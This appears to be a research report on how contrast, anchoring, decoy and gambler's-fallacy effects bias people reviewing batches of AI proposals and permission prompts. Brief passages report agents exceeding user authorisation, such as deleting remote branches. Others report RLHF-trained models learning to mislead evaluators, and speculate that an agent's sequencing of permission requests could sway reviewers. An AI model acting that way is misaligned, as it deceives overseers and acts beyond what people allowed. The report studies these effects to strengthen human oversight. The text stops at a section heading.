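# Contrast and decoy effects when people review batches of AI proposals

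## What can go wrong when one person reviews many AI proposals together?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene when their judgment, agreed criteria or the law requires it. They measure its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of the resulting harms.

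People often review AI proposals in batches. A developer gets several versions of one code change, an annotator gets a few hundred machine-suggested labels, and a research lead gets a page of experiment ideas. Here, a batch is a set of AI proposals that one person reviews in one sitting, side by side or one after another.

Earlier proposals can affect how a reviewer judges later ones, though ideally each would be judged on its own merits. A reviewer who has just rejected several broken proposals may be more favorable to the next one that seems all right. Or the failures may make the reviewer more wary, so they check the next one more closely.

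### Choosing and approving

Suppose a web shop crashes when a customer enters the same discount code twice. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps) offers three patches (small changes to the program). Patch A removes discount codes altogether, patch B stops the crash but applies the discount twice, and patch C ignores the second entry. The developer sees all three side by side and picks one.

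Commercial tools support this format. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can produce several responses to one task so that the user can pick the best, according to the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a developer can give one task to agents from different companies and compare their solutions, according to GitHub's *Pick your agent*.

In the other format, a queue, the reviewer answers yes or no to each request, usually before seeing the next. For example, an agent tidying up a software project might ask permission to run the tests, then to install a package, then to delete the only copy of a customer database, then to delete some old branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared server. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default, and users approved 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's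 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check now makes most of those decisions on several plans, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Some systems ask people both to choose between options, which is a relative judgment, and to approve them, which is an absolute one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model the verdict with two perceived qualities, *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ, and an acceptance threshold *r*. In their model, the voter rejects both answers if the better one falls below *r*, and otherwise prefers the better one.

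People can become harder to satisfy while still ranking the options much as before. Between January and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.91 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. If a tool lets a reviewer pick a winner but not reject the whole set, the reviewer can't say that none of the proposals is good enough, and the best proposal in a poor set gets accepted.

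### Three kinds of proposal

Patch A is *obviously bad* because almost any reviewer sees its fault at once. Patch B is *plausible but flawed*. The reviewer should reject it, but its fault shows only under careful checking, and a developer who tests only whether the crash is gone will miss it. Patch C is *sound*, and the reviewer should approve it. A *false approval* is the approval of a flawed proposal. A proposal's *companions* are the other proposals in the batch, which the reviewer sees beside or before it.

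Agents make plausible but flawed proposals in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Each action looks like reasonable problem-solving, and a reviewer who reads only the command won't see that it went beyond what the user had authorised.

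Proposals with faults that a reviewer could find but might miss matter most for oversight, because they cause most of the damage that gets past review. Nearly everyone catches the obviously bad proposals, and wrongly rejecting a sound one usually means some lost time and a second attempt.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training makes such faults more common among the errors that remain. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to its judges, so it pushes the model away from errors they spot but still rewards work containing errors they miss. The surviving errors therefore resemble those that people do not spot, and later human review is poorly placed to catch them. The argument concerns research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, especially tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed.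 It has less force where a good automatic test can settle the matter.

They argue this without measuring it, but some older experiments point the same way. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. After the training, their false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they accepted) rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and by 18.3% on a programming task, although the models had not improved at either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reported a similar result. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language also became more frequent. The models in both studies are well behind current ones, so the direction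 of the results is more informative than the percentages.

### Defining the effect

Take one plausible but flawed proposal, *f*, and put it in two batches. In one, its companions are obviously bad. In the other, they are ordinary, meaning the mix that the queue usually holds. The effect is the difference in approval rates:

Δ = P(approve *f* | obviously bad companions) − P(approve *f* | ordinary companions)

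A positive Δ means that reviewers are more likely to approve the flawed proposal because of the bad proposals shown alongside it, while a negative Δ means that the bad proposals make reviewers more careful, or at least more inclined to say no.

The definition is counterfactual because it compares what happened to a proposal with what would have happened to the same proposal in a different batch. A reviewer can see *f* for the first time only once, so researchers have to estimate Δ by assigning reviewers or batches at random. Holding *f* fixed matters because bad batches differ in other ways. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably produce more blunders and more subtle faults. The raw count of false approvals would then rise in those batches even if no reviewer's judgment had shifted.

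Side-by-side choices can also be misleading, because developers may pick a patch more often without judging it any differently. If a second useless patch replaces the sound patch C, developers will pick patch B more often simply because its serious competitor is gone. A perfectly consistent reviewer would do the same. Studying judgment therefore requires keeping the serious competitors in place and varying only the other patches, or asking for a separate yes or no on each patch.

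### Threshold and sensitivity

If Δ is positive, reviewers may have become more lenient or worse at seeing faults. Signal detection theory can distinguish these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who must catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

In the theory's simplest form, the reviewer's impression of each proposal's quality is a single number. Sound proposals get higher numbers than flawed ones on average, but the two distributions overlap. The reviewer approves every proposal whose number is above the *approval threshold*. *Sensitivity*, written *d′*, measures how well the reviewer tells sound proposals from flawed ones, regardless of where the threshold is. It equals the distance between the two averages divided by the distributions' shared standard deviation.

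In a hypothetical example, flawed proposals have a mean of 0 and sound ones a mean of 1.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, so *d′* is 1.5. With the threshold at 1.0, the reviewer approves 15.9% of the flawed proposals and 69.1% of the sound ones. If the threshold falls to 0.7, the reviewer approves 24.2% of the flawed proposals and 78.8% of the sound ones. If obviously bad proposals in the same batch caused that drop in the threshold, Δ for a typical flawed proposal would be 8.3 percentage points.

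False approvals can rise by the same amount even if the threshold doesn't change. Suppose a tired reviewer misses some faults, so the average impression of flawed proposals rises from 0 to 0.3. Sensitivity then falls to 1.2.

| Case | Threshold | Sensitivity | Flawed approved | Sound approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 1.5 | 15.9% | 69.1% |
| Lower threshold | 0.7 | 1.5 | 24.2% | 78.8% |
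| Lower sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.2 | 24.2% | 69.1% |

The last two cases have the same rate of false approvals, but they differ in how many sound proposals the reviewer approves, and they need different remedies. A reviewer whose threshold has slipped can still see faults as well as before. Written criteria or a few reference examples of known quality can help move the threshold back, which fully restores the reviewer's original performance. For a reviewer who has lost sensitivity, a stricter threshold is a poor remedy. Getting false approvals back to 15.9% would take a threshold of 1.3, at which the reviewer approves only 57.9% of the sound proposals. More time per item, better tests or a break would address the loss of sensitivity itself.

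Researchers can't observe impressions directly, so they estimate *d′* and the threshold from approval rates. If *H* is the share of sound proposals approved, *F* is the share of flawed ones approved, and *z* is the function that converts a proportion into standard-deviation units, then *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). The usual measure of the threshold is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], which is its distance from the midpoint between the average impressions of sound and flawed proposals. In the example, *c* falls from 0.25 to −0.05 when the threshold drops. It also falls to 0.10 for the tired reviewer, because the midpoint has moved. A change in *c* alone therefore does not prove that the reviewer's threshold has shifted.

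Measuring how well people review proposals requires both the rate at which they catch errors and the rate at which they flag correct work. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) make this point about studies of sustained attention in *Beyond detection rate*. Researchers there have long read a fall in detections as a fall in sensitivity, but a shift in threshold can also produce it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that a test of how well people check AI work will give high scores to people who suspect everything if it counts only the errors they catch.

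Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. In a batch with equal numbers of sound and flawed proposals, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.7 raises accuracy slightly, from 76.6% to 77.3%, but increases false approvals by half. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a similar effect. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some with AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than those who had no AI help, but neither their accuracy nor their sensitivity differed significantly. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different. The study doesn't measure Δ, because the thresholds moved in response to AI advice rather than companion proposals. It does show that a review set-up can shift a threshold without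 a noticeable change in accuracy.

### Contrast, assimilation, anchoring and decoys

Reviewers judge a proposal partly against a *comparison standard*, a level of quality set partly by what they have seen recently. Several effects that people often group together as "bias" affect that judgment in different ways.

A *contrast effect* shifts the judgment of an item away from the items seen before or beside it, so the item looks better when those are bad. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski found that interviewers in real admission and hiring interviews rated a candidate lower when the other candidates they saw were better. If contrast makes sound and flawed proposals look better by the same amount, the approval rates will look the same as if the reviewer had lowered the threshold for approval.

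*Assimilation* happens when a reviewer's judgement of an item shifts towards their judgement of the items around it, so that it looks worse after or beside bad ones. A reviewer who has just read two absurd requests from an agent may find the third suspect before reading it properly.

*Anchoring* happens when a value considered earlier pulls an estimate towards it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion, an idea the paper credits to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Anchoring can look just like assimilation, but the anchor can be something other than another proposal, such as a confidence score of 95% printed next to a patch.

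In a *decoy effect*, also called the attraction effect, people choose one option more often because another was added that is clearly worse than it but not clearly worse than its rival. Suppose one patch is short but misses a rare case, and its rival is long but complete. A third patch that is slightly longer than the short one and misses more cases is a decoy for the short one, because it is worse than the short patch on both counts but still shorter than the complete one. A patch that is worse than both on every count does not fit the definition.

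### Which way does it go?

The direction of the effect is an open empirical question. Contrast would make Δ positive. The *gambler's fallacy*, the mistaken belief that a run of one outcome makes the opposite outcome due, would also make Δ positive if a reviewer who has said no five times feels that a yes must be coming. Assimilation would make Δ negative, as would distrust of an agent that keeps failing.

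Studies of sports judges, who score one performance after another, have conflicting results. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports contrast among diving judges and notes that earlier research had found assimilation in gymnastics. Joustra, also studying gymnastics, found no relationship between an athlete's score and the previous athlete's. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* describes one proposed explanation, that judges assimilate two items when they seem similar and contrast them when they seem different. This is hard to turn into a prediction for AI review, because a subtly flawed proposal and an absurd one may come from the same agent in the same minute but differ enormously in how good they look.

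Chatbot Arena provides a rare test of contrast effects with AI outputs, because the platform, not the voter, decides which models appear. If contrast carried over from one comparison to the next, people would judge more harshly just after seeing a strong model. Chen and colleagues did not find this. For every 100 points added to the rating of the better model in the previous comparison, the share of "both are bad" votes changed by −0.11 percentage points (standard error 0.09). When they compared each voter's votes with one another, the change was −0.25 points (standard error 0.09), so voters were very slightly milder after a strong model. This is evidence against a large carry-over effect, at least among voters in 2023 and 2024. It is much weaker evidence about a reviewer who has just rejected several failures in a row, because a low-rated model often gives an acceptable answer.

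## Why might a bad proposal change how the next one is judged?

Suppose a reviewer rejects three broken patches in a row, then approves a fourth that they would have rejected on another day. The three failures may have made the fourth patch look better than it was. Or the reviewer may have judged its quality accurately but felt it was time to approve something. Reference examples might help with the first problem, but they would do little for a reviewer who feels they should approve a certain number of patches.

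### A shifted comparison standard

In the simplest model of contrast, the reviewer judges a proposal partly by its own quality and partly by how far it lies above or below the comparison standard:

judged quality = *q* + *s*(*q* − *n*)

Here *q* is the quality the reviewer perceives, *n* is the standard, and *s* is the strength of the comparison. Suppose a patch has a *q* of 6 and *s* is 0.2. If recent failures have lowered the standard to 2, the judged quality is 6.8, compared with 5.6 if the standard is 8. A reviewer with a threshold of 6.5 approves the patch in the first case and rejects it in the second, even though the perceived quality is the same in both.

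Rearranging the formula gives (6.5 + 0.2*n*)/1.2 as the lowest *q* that is approved. This is 5.75 when the standard is 2 and 6.75 when it is 8. Lowering the standard therefore has the same effect as lowering the approval threshold. Sensitivity stays the same because the formula multiplies every impression by the same factor.

Psychologists disagree about where *n* comes from. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) compares Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory with its rivals. In Helson's theory, the standard is a weighted average of all of a person's relevant experience, including experience from long before the session. For example, when people were asked at what age an adult is neither young nor old, children of about ten said 36 on average and people in their seventies said about 49. If reviewers work this way, a few bad patches should barely move the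 average for a developer who has already read thousands.

Radbruch and Schiprowski use a different rule for their interviewers, called *associative recall*. People recall an earlier case more readily when its context, which includes its time and features, is more like that of the present case. Recent and similar cases therefore weigh most in *n*. Suppose the reviewer saw two patches of quality 7 in the morning and has just rejected one of quality 2. If all three counted equally, *n* would be 5.3, and a new patch of quality 6 would have a judged quality of 6.1, below the threshold. If the rejected patch gets 80% of the weight because it is recent and similar to the new one, *n* falls to 3.0 and the judged quality rises to 6.6, so the new patch passes.

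Because memories' weights are shares of a fixed total, an ordinary patch reviewed after the failure takes some of the failure's share. Contrast should therefore weaken more than it would during an idle pause of the same length. Long experience should give little protection against contrast under this rule, because last year's patches are too remote to come to mind. Adaptation-level theory implies the opposite, and the interview data fit associative recall better.

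In Radbruch and Schiprowski's version, *s* grows with the gap between the item and the standard instead of staying fixed, so an absurd proposal should have a disproportionately large effect. They also expect contrast to work mainly within one attribute. A patch that doesn't run would then make the next one seem more functional, but would do less to improve the reviewer's opinion of its security. This could limit the damage, since an obviously bad proposal usually has a visible fault, while the flaw in a plausible one is usually hidden. It won't help much if the reviewer forms only an overall impression and never scores security separately.

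### Place in the range and rank

A single average throws away most of what a reviewer could know about a batch. Range-frequency theory keeps more of it. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes a rating as a weighted average of two proportions: how far up the range the item lies, and what share of the items lie below it. Written out for a batch:

range value = (*q* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

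frequency value = (rank from the bottom − 1) / (number of items − 1)

rating = *w* × frequency value + (1 − *w*) × range value

The weight *w* is typically about 0.5, according to Birnbaum and Rouvere, so a proposal's rating is roughly the average of its position in the batch's range and the share of the other proposals that fall below it. In the batch {1, 2, 3, 6, 9}, a proposal of quality 6 is five-eighths of the way up the range and above three of the other four, so its rating is the average of 0.625 and 0.75, or 0.69. In the batch {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, both values are 0.25, so the same proposal is rated 0.25. A reviewer who approves anything above the middle of the scale would therefore approve it only in the first batch.

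A researcher can test range-frequency theory against a single comparison standard by holding the mean fixed and changing a proposal's rank. The batches {1, 1, 6, 7, 7, 7, 9} and {1, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9} have the same minimum, maximum and mean. If the standard *n* is the mean, the proposal of quality 6 gets the same judged quality in both. Range-frequency theory gives it 0.48 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second, because it outranks two proposals in the first and four in the second.

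Birnbaum and Rouvere asked 325 people to imagine finding a list of what 22 colleagues earned for the same work, and to rate how happy they would be with each salary. The study used two lists with the same lowest and highest salaries. A salary of $46,000 ranked ninth from the bottom in one list and fourteenth in the other. People rated it significantly higher where it ranked fourteenth, even though that list had a slightly higher average.

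This result leaves out 104 participants with unusual answers. Among them, 34 gave every salary the lowest rating and 14 gave every salary the highest. Some of the first group commented that nobody could live on such pay, and some of the second found the amounts unbelievably high. Their outside standards apparently outweighed any effect of the other salaries on the list. The other proposals in a batch may have just as little effect on a reviewer with a firm outside criterion, such as a test suite that a patch must pass.

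Category judgments, which are closer than happiness ratings to a yes or no on a code change, seem to follow the same pattern. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, changing how often blue stimuli appeared shifted where people drew the boundary of the colour category. Both range-frequency theory and a rival theory, in which only the decision criterion moves, could predict the size and time course of the shift. In a separate task without category labels, the mix of stimuli also changed how similar the colours looked, which suggests that some of the effect is perceptual.

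When applied to review, the formula implies that the first terrible proposal raises the ratings of the others more than a second one does. Adding an item of quality 1 to {5, 6, 7, 8, 9} lifts the rating of the 6 from 0.25 to 0.51, because it both stretches the range and improves the 6's rank. A second item of quality 1 changes only the rank, so the rating rises only to 0.56.

Range-frequency theory also predicts that a terrible proposal can make reviewers less sensitive to differences between later ones. Before the terrible proposal arrives, a flawed proposal of quality 6 and a sound one of quality 7 have ratings 0.25 apart. Afterwards the gap is 0.16, because both now sit in the crowded upper part of a longer range. If the reviewer's ratings are as noisy as before, the two proposals become harder to tell apart. A shifted comparison standard would not change sensitivity, so a drop in *d′*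 after obviously bad proposals would support range-frequency theory, provided that fatigue and lapses of attention can't explain it.

### Judgments that stay put while decisions move

After a bad proposal, a reviewer prone to the gambler's fallacy expects the next one to be better before opening it. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, trace the fallacy to a belief that short sequences should resemble the long run. People often think that five tosses of a fair coin are more likely to give heads, tails, heads, tails, heads than four heads and then a tail, though the two sequences are equally likely.

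The expectation does more harm when the evidence about a proposal is weak, as it can be for a plausible but flawed one. Suppose a reviewer needs to be 70% sure that a patch is sound, and a quick check turns up evidence twice as likely from a sound patch as from a flawed one. Starting from 50%, the reviewer ends at 67% and rejects the patch. If three earlier rejections have raised the starting point to 60%, the same evidence leads to 75%, and the reviewer accepts it. If the check instead finds a glaring fault, twenty times as likely in a flawed patch as in a sound one, the reviewer ends at 5% or 7% and rejects the patch either way. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue similarly note that more effort or better information can reduce errors even if the false expectation survives.

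Contrast and the gambler's fallacy can produce identical decisions, but the fallacy acts before the reviewer sees the item and contrast acts only afterwards. An experimenter can therefore separate them by asking for a forecast first, such as "How likely is the next patch to be sound?" Approval records contain no forecasts, so researchers who have only those records must rely on indirect signs. A long streak of failures should strengthen the fallacy, since each one makes a success seem more overdue. Contrast also depends on how bad the rejected item was, whereas the simple form of the fallacy depends only on whether the last item was rejected. The two large field studies that tested for this second difference got opposite results.

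Expecting a success after several failures is sometimes reasonable. Suppose the reviewer knows that exactly one of five patches passes a hidden test. Each patch starts with a 20% chance of being the good one, and once the reviewer has correctly rejected three, each of the remaining two has a 50% chance. The same reasoning is a fallacy when an agent's attempts don't come from a fixed pool.

Informal quotas can produce a similar pattern. A reviewer who feels that about three proposals in ten ought to pass will have approved too few after six straight rejections, and may become more lenient. If quotas were the cause, only the tally would matter, so five rejections and one approval should have the same effect in any order. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that order did matter among the decision-makers they studied, even with the share of recent approvals held constant. This is evidence against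 quotas, unless people remember only their latest decision.

A reviewer may also worry about how the record looks to others. Someone who understands chance might still approve a doubtful patch because a manager would see ten rejections as obstruction. That motive should disappear if nobody else can see the sequence. When the criteria are vague, the reviewer may also use the batch to work out how strict to be. In a standard model of this learning, the order of earlier items doesn't matter, and experienced reviewers react less to them.

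### Granting the smaller request

Agents that ask for permission may also benefit from what psychologists call the *door-in-the-face* effect: people are more willing to grant a modest request after refusing a large one. A coding agent could make requests in this order even if nobody designed it to, for example by asking to delete some old branches after being refused permission to delete a production database.

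In one of the original experiments, from 1975, Robert Cialdini's team approached 72 students at Arizona State University (Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do social psychology findings persist over time*). They asked some of the students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years and, after the students refused, to help with a single two-hour trip to the zoo. Half of these students agreed to the trip, compared with 17% of those who heard only the smaller request. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne and found that 51% and 25% agreed, respectively (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*).

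The average effect is much smaller. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 across 89 comparisons of whether people agreed to a request, and 0.08 across 53 comparisons of whether they carried it out. If half of all people comply overall, a correlation of 0.14 means that roughly 57% comply when a larger request comes first and 43% when it doesn't.

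Cialdini's explanation was reciprocity, meaning that the other person feels obliged to give something in return when the requester backs down. Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976), in *Perceptual contrast versus reciprocal concession as mediators of induced compliance*, suspected instead that the second request seemed less demanding next to the first. They telephoned 77 students and separately varied how easy the second request was for the student and how useful it was to the caller. Making the request easier raised agreement, but the caller's sacrifice had little effect. When the second request was easier for the student but just as useful to the caller, 79% agreed. When it was less useful to the caller but no easier for the student, 40% agreed, which was not significantly more than the 29% who agreed to a single request.

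Contrast alone doesn't easily explain some other results. In one of the 1975 experiments, the effect disappeared when a different person made the second request. *To comply or not comply* (1975) reports a reversal. Only 22% of people who had faced an unreasonably long survey agreed to a shorter one from a different organisation, compared with 33% of people who had received no earlier request. Miller and colleagues reply that people may have no reason to compare requests from separate sources. The Cologne replication doesn't show which explanation is right. One group first heard a request as small as the second and complied less, but both explanations predict that.

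Making a large request before a smaller one may work less well for an AI system, since a reviewer may feel no obligation to return a machine's concession. Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?*, tested this approach with a humanoid robot and 102 passers-by in a German town. Among those who heard the large request first, 42% agreed to one of the two requests, compared with 51% of those who heard only the small one, but the difference was not significant. A quarter agreed to the large request, which undermines the usual comparison because only the less willing people went on to hear the small one. The experiment does not support the effect with a robot, and it is weak evidence about permission prompts, where the reviewer risks damage to a project rather than the loss of an afternoon.

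### Failures that make a reviewer stricter

Anchoring pulls the other way. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Their median estimates were 25 and 45. If a rejected patch serves as the anchor *v*, a simple version is:

judged quality = *q* + *a*(*v* − *q*)

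With *a* at 0.1, an anchor of 2 lowers the judged quality of a patch from 6 to 5.6. This formula is the contrast formula with its sign reversed, so if the same bad patch acts as both anchor and comparison standard, the two effects subtract, leaving a net weight of *s* − *a*. If an experiment finds no change in approvals, companions may have no influence, or the two effects may be equal in size and cancel out.

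Whether a bad proposal makes the next one look better or worse may depend on how bad it is. Miller and colleagues draw on older research in which an anchor near the end of the usual range pulled judgments toward it, while one far beyond the range pushed them away. If the same holds for proposals, a slightly weak one would make the next look worse, and an absurd one would make it look better.

How reviewers group proposals may also matter. Krueger and Clement (1994) asked people to estimate the average temperature on 48 days of the year. Their estimates for days in the same month were too close together, and in a second experiment this pull within months accounted for the whole distortion. If reviewers group proposals by the system that produced them, a bad proposal could similarly lower their ratings of that system's other proposals. Associative recall implies the opposite, because similar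 items are the strongest standard of comparison and should produce the most contrast. An experiment that varies similarity while holding quality fixed would help show which effect is stronger.

The most ordinary reason for judging the next proposal more strictly is that a bad one is evidence that the system is less reliable. Suppose the reviewer's opinion of its reliability is a Beta(8, 2) distribution, which is equivalent to remembering eight successes and two failures. The expected reliability is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.80. Each new failure adds one to the second number, so the estimate falls to 0.73, then 0.67, and after three failures to 8/13, or 0.62. If the reviewer had ten times as much evidence, Beta(80, 20), the same three failures would lower the estimate only to 0.78.

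The lower estimate changes what the reviewer should do with an ambiguous patch. Suppose a check finds a warning sign that is twice as likely in a flawed patch as in a sound one. The reviewer's probability that the patch is sound would fall to 0.67 from a starting estimate of 0.80, or to 0.44 from a starting estimate of 0.62. A reviewer who approves any patch that is more likely sound than not would approve this one in the first case and reject it in the second.

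This makes Δ negative, but it is not a bias if the earlier failures predict the next one. They do predict it when the same system is working on the same kind of task under the same conditions. They predict much less if the faults came from a missing file that someone has since restored, or if a supervisor planted the bad proposals to test the reviewer. Three failures with a shared cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and counting them once would leave the estimate at 0.73. A reviewer who ignores these differences is overreacting, even if being stricter happens to catch more faults.

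When several different systems fail at one task, their failures are also evidence that the task is hard, so a careful reviewer would trust the next attempt less, whoever made it. An experiment that labels proposals with different sources therefore stops reviewers from carrying over what they learned about a system, but they can still carry over what they learned about the task.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

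The predictions below are about how reviewers judge a plausible but flawed proposal after seeing obviously bad ones. Each prediction assumes the simplest version of one mechanism, though several may affect a real reviewer at once.

| Mechanism | Approval | If the proposals are similar | If the failures form a streak | After a delay | If the reviewer knows they come from different systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
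| Comparison standard with associative recall | Rises | Stronger | Each failure lowers the standard; no extra effect of an unbroken run | Fades, faster if other items intervene | Weaker |
| Range and rank | Rises | No role, if all belong to one batch | More failures improve the rank; order is irrelevant | No change while the batch stays in mind | Weaker if each system gets its own scale |
| Gambler's fallacy | Rises | No role | Stronger with a longer run | Fades as the run slips from memory | Weaker if each system has its own sequence |
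| Informal quota | Rises | No role | Only the tally matters | Lasts until the quota period ends | No change if one quota covers all |
| Door-in-the-face | Rises | Needs a related but smaller request | One refusal is enough | Probably fades | Disappears or reverses |
| Anchoring | Falls | Stronger when quality is close | No special role | Probably fades | Weaker if reviewers group by system |
| Learning about the source | Falls | Stronger for the same kind of task | Each failure counts; order is irrelevant | Lasts until new evidence arrives | Mostly disappears, unless the task itself is hard |

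## What do studies of interviewing, grading and other one-by-one judgments show?

The strongest field evidence comes from Radbruch and Schiprowski's analysis of 29,466 interviews for a German study grant and 8,423 at a large consulting company. Grant interviewers saw 12 candidates over two days and rated each from 1 to 10, with 8 or more counting as a vote to admit. The company's interviewers usually saw three candidates in a day and rated each from 1 to 3, with 3 meaning "hire". Both organisations matched candidates to interviewers and time slots almost at random, and neither set a daily quota.

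### How much the previous candidate matters

Interviewers were less likely to say yes to a candidate if they had said yes to the one before. For the grant, the chance of a yes fell by 5.7 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual 37% rate. At the company, it fell by 13.1 points, or about 40% of the usual 31% rate.

Those figures compare judgments that follow a yes with judgments that follow a no. Δ compares bad companions with ordinary ones, and an ordinary predecessor sometimes gets a yes. Replacing an ordinary predecessor with a certain rejection would therefore raise the next case's chance of a yes by 2.1 points for the grant (37% of 5.7) and by 4.1 points at the company.

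Radbruch and Schiprowski measured each candidate's quality by averaging two ratings that other evaluators had given independently, so the measure didn't depend on the interviewer's own votes. For the grant, a one-standard-deviation rise in the previous candidate's quality lowered a candidate's rating about a quarter as much as an equal fall in the candidate's own quality. At the company, it lowered the rating nearly half as much.

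The other candidates in a grant interviewer's series also affected a candidate's rating, including those who came later, because interviewers could revise their ratings at the end. But the previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate. Neither revising ratings nor combining three evaluators' views removed this influence. Each candidate had two assessments that could follow another candidate's, and one extra yes among those two preceding candidates cut the final chance of admission or hiring by about 20%.

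In the grant interviews, the effect roughly halved when two interviews were an hour or more apart, and it had almost disappeared by the next day. Having another interview in between mattered more than the time that had passed. A candidate seen more than 90 minutes earlier, with no one interviewed since, had more influence than a candidate seen within the past 90 minutes but followed by someone else.

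The effect was stronger when consecutive candidates were alike. Radbruch and Schiprowski counted how many characteristics two candidates shared, such as gender and field of study. A yes for the previous candidate lowered the current candidate's chance of a yes by about 8 percentage points when the previous candidate was more like the current one than the candidate two places back was, and by about 2 when the previous candidate was less like the current one. Large differences in quality between consecutive candidates accounted for most of the influence, as the contrast model with associative recall predicts.

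### Contrast or the gambler's fallacy

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found the same pattern of reversals in three other jobs, but favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation. Their asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by US judges between 1985 and 2013. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges normally took them in the order of filing. Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases on average, but were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant it if they had granted it in the previous case. The difference reached 3.3 points in narrower samples that excluded judges who decide nearly every case the same way.

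In a field experiment in India, loan officers reviewed files in random order, and the researchers knew the true quality of each loan. Order alone reversed up to 9% of decisions among officers who approved a moderate share of loans and were on a flat pay scheme. The effect was weaker when pay depended more on accuracy and when officers spent longer on a file.

Baseball umpires have a more exact standard, since a pitch the batter lets go by is a strike if it crossed a fixed zone and a ball if it missed. For pitches in the same place, umpires were 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one. The effect more than doubled for pitches near the edge of the zone.

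The effect was at least as strong when the previous call had been obvious and correct. An obvious ball followed by a borderline pitch resembles an absurd AI proposal followed by a plausible but flawed one. However, the estimate combines obvious balls with obvious strikes, so it doesn't show that obvious balls alone had this effect.

The two research teams ran several of the same tests to find out what caused the reversals:

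| Test | Interviewers | Judges, loan officers and umpires |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the previous case, with the decision on it held fixed | Still matters | No detectable effect among judges and loan officers |
| Two earlier decisions in the same direction | No stronger than one | Stronger than one |
| Long experience | No protection | Weaker effect among judges and loan officers |
| Similar neighbouring cases | Stronger effect | Stronger effect among judges |
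| Longer gap between cases | Weaker effect | Weaker effect among judges |

The results in the first two rows fit contrast better among interviewers and the gambler's fallacy better elsewhere. Contrast should depend on how good the previous case was, while the gambler's fallacy should grow with a streak.

Radbruch and Schiprowski also base an argument on the company's separate scores for cognitive and non-cognitive skills. Stronger cognitive skills in the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's cognitive score almost three times as much as stronger non-cognitive skills did. A general feeling that a weak candidate is due would not produce such a large difference. The corresponding difference for non-cognitive scores was smaller and not statistically significant.

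The results count against simple learning, in which interviewers use earlier candidates to work out what standard to apply. The order of earlier candidates mattered, and experience did not reduce the effect. If interviewers were learning, they should also have learned more from a candidate whose quality was clear, but the previous candidate had no more influence when the other two evaluators agreed about that candidate's quality.

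These tests don't rule out more elaborate theories, in which an interviewer might form a separate expectation for each skill and each type of candidate, or learn mostly from recent cases. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue can't rule out contrast either, since they may have measured the quality of earlier cases badly. Measurement error would tend to hide an effect of quality, so their null result is weaker evidence than the positive result from the interviews. Still, I shouldn't expect one mechanism to fit every job.

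An interviewer has more room than an umpire to compare each case with the last one, because the interviewer builds up an overall impression while the umpire applies a written rule within a second.

Contrast also appears in financial markets. As Chen, Moskowitz and Shue describe it, *A Tough Act to Follow* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2018) found that a company's earnings news impressed investors less if unrelated companies had announced good news the day before. The gambler's fallacy explains this result less well, because it would lead investors to expect weaker news after good news, which should have made them easier to impress.

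### When scores follow the previous score

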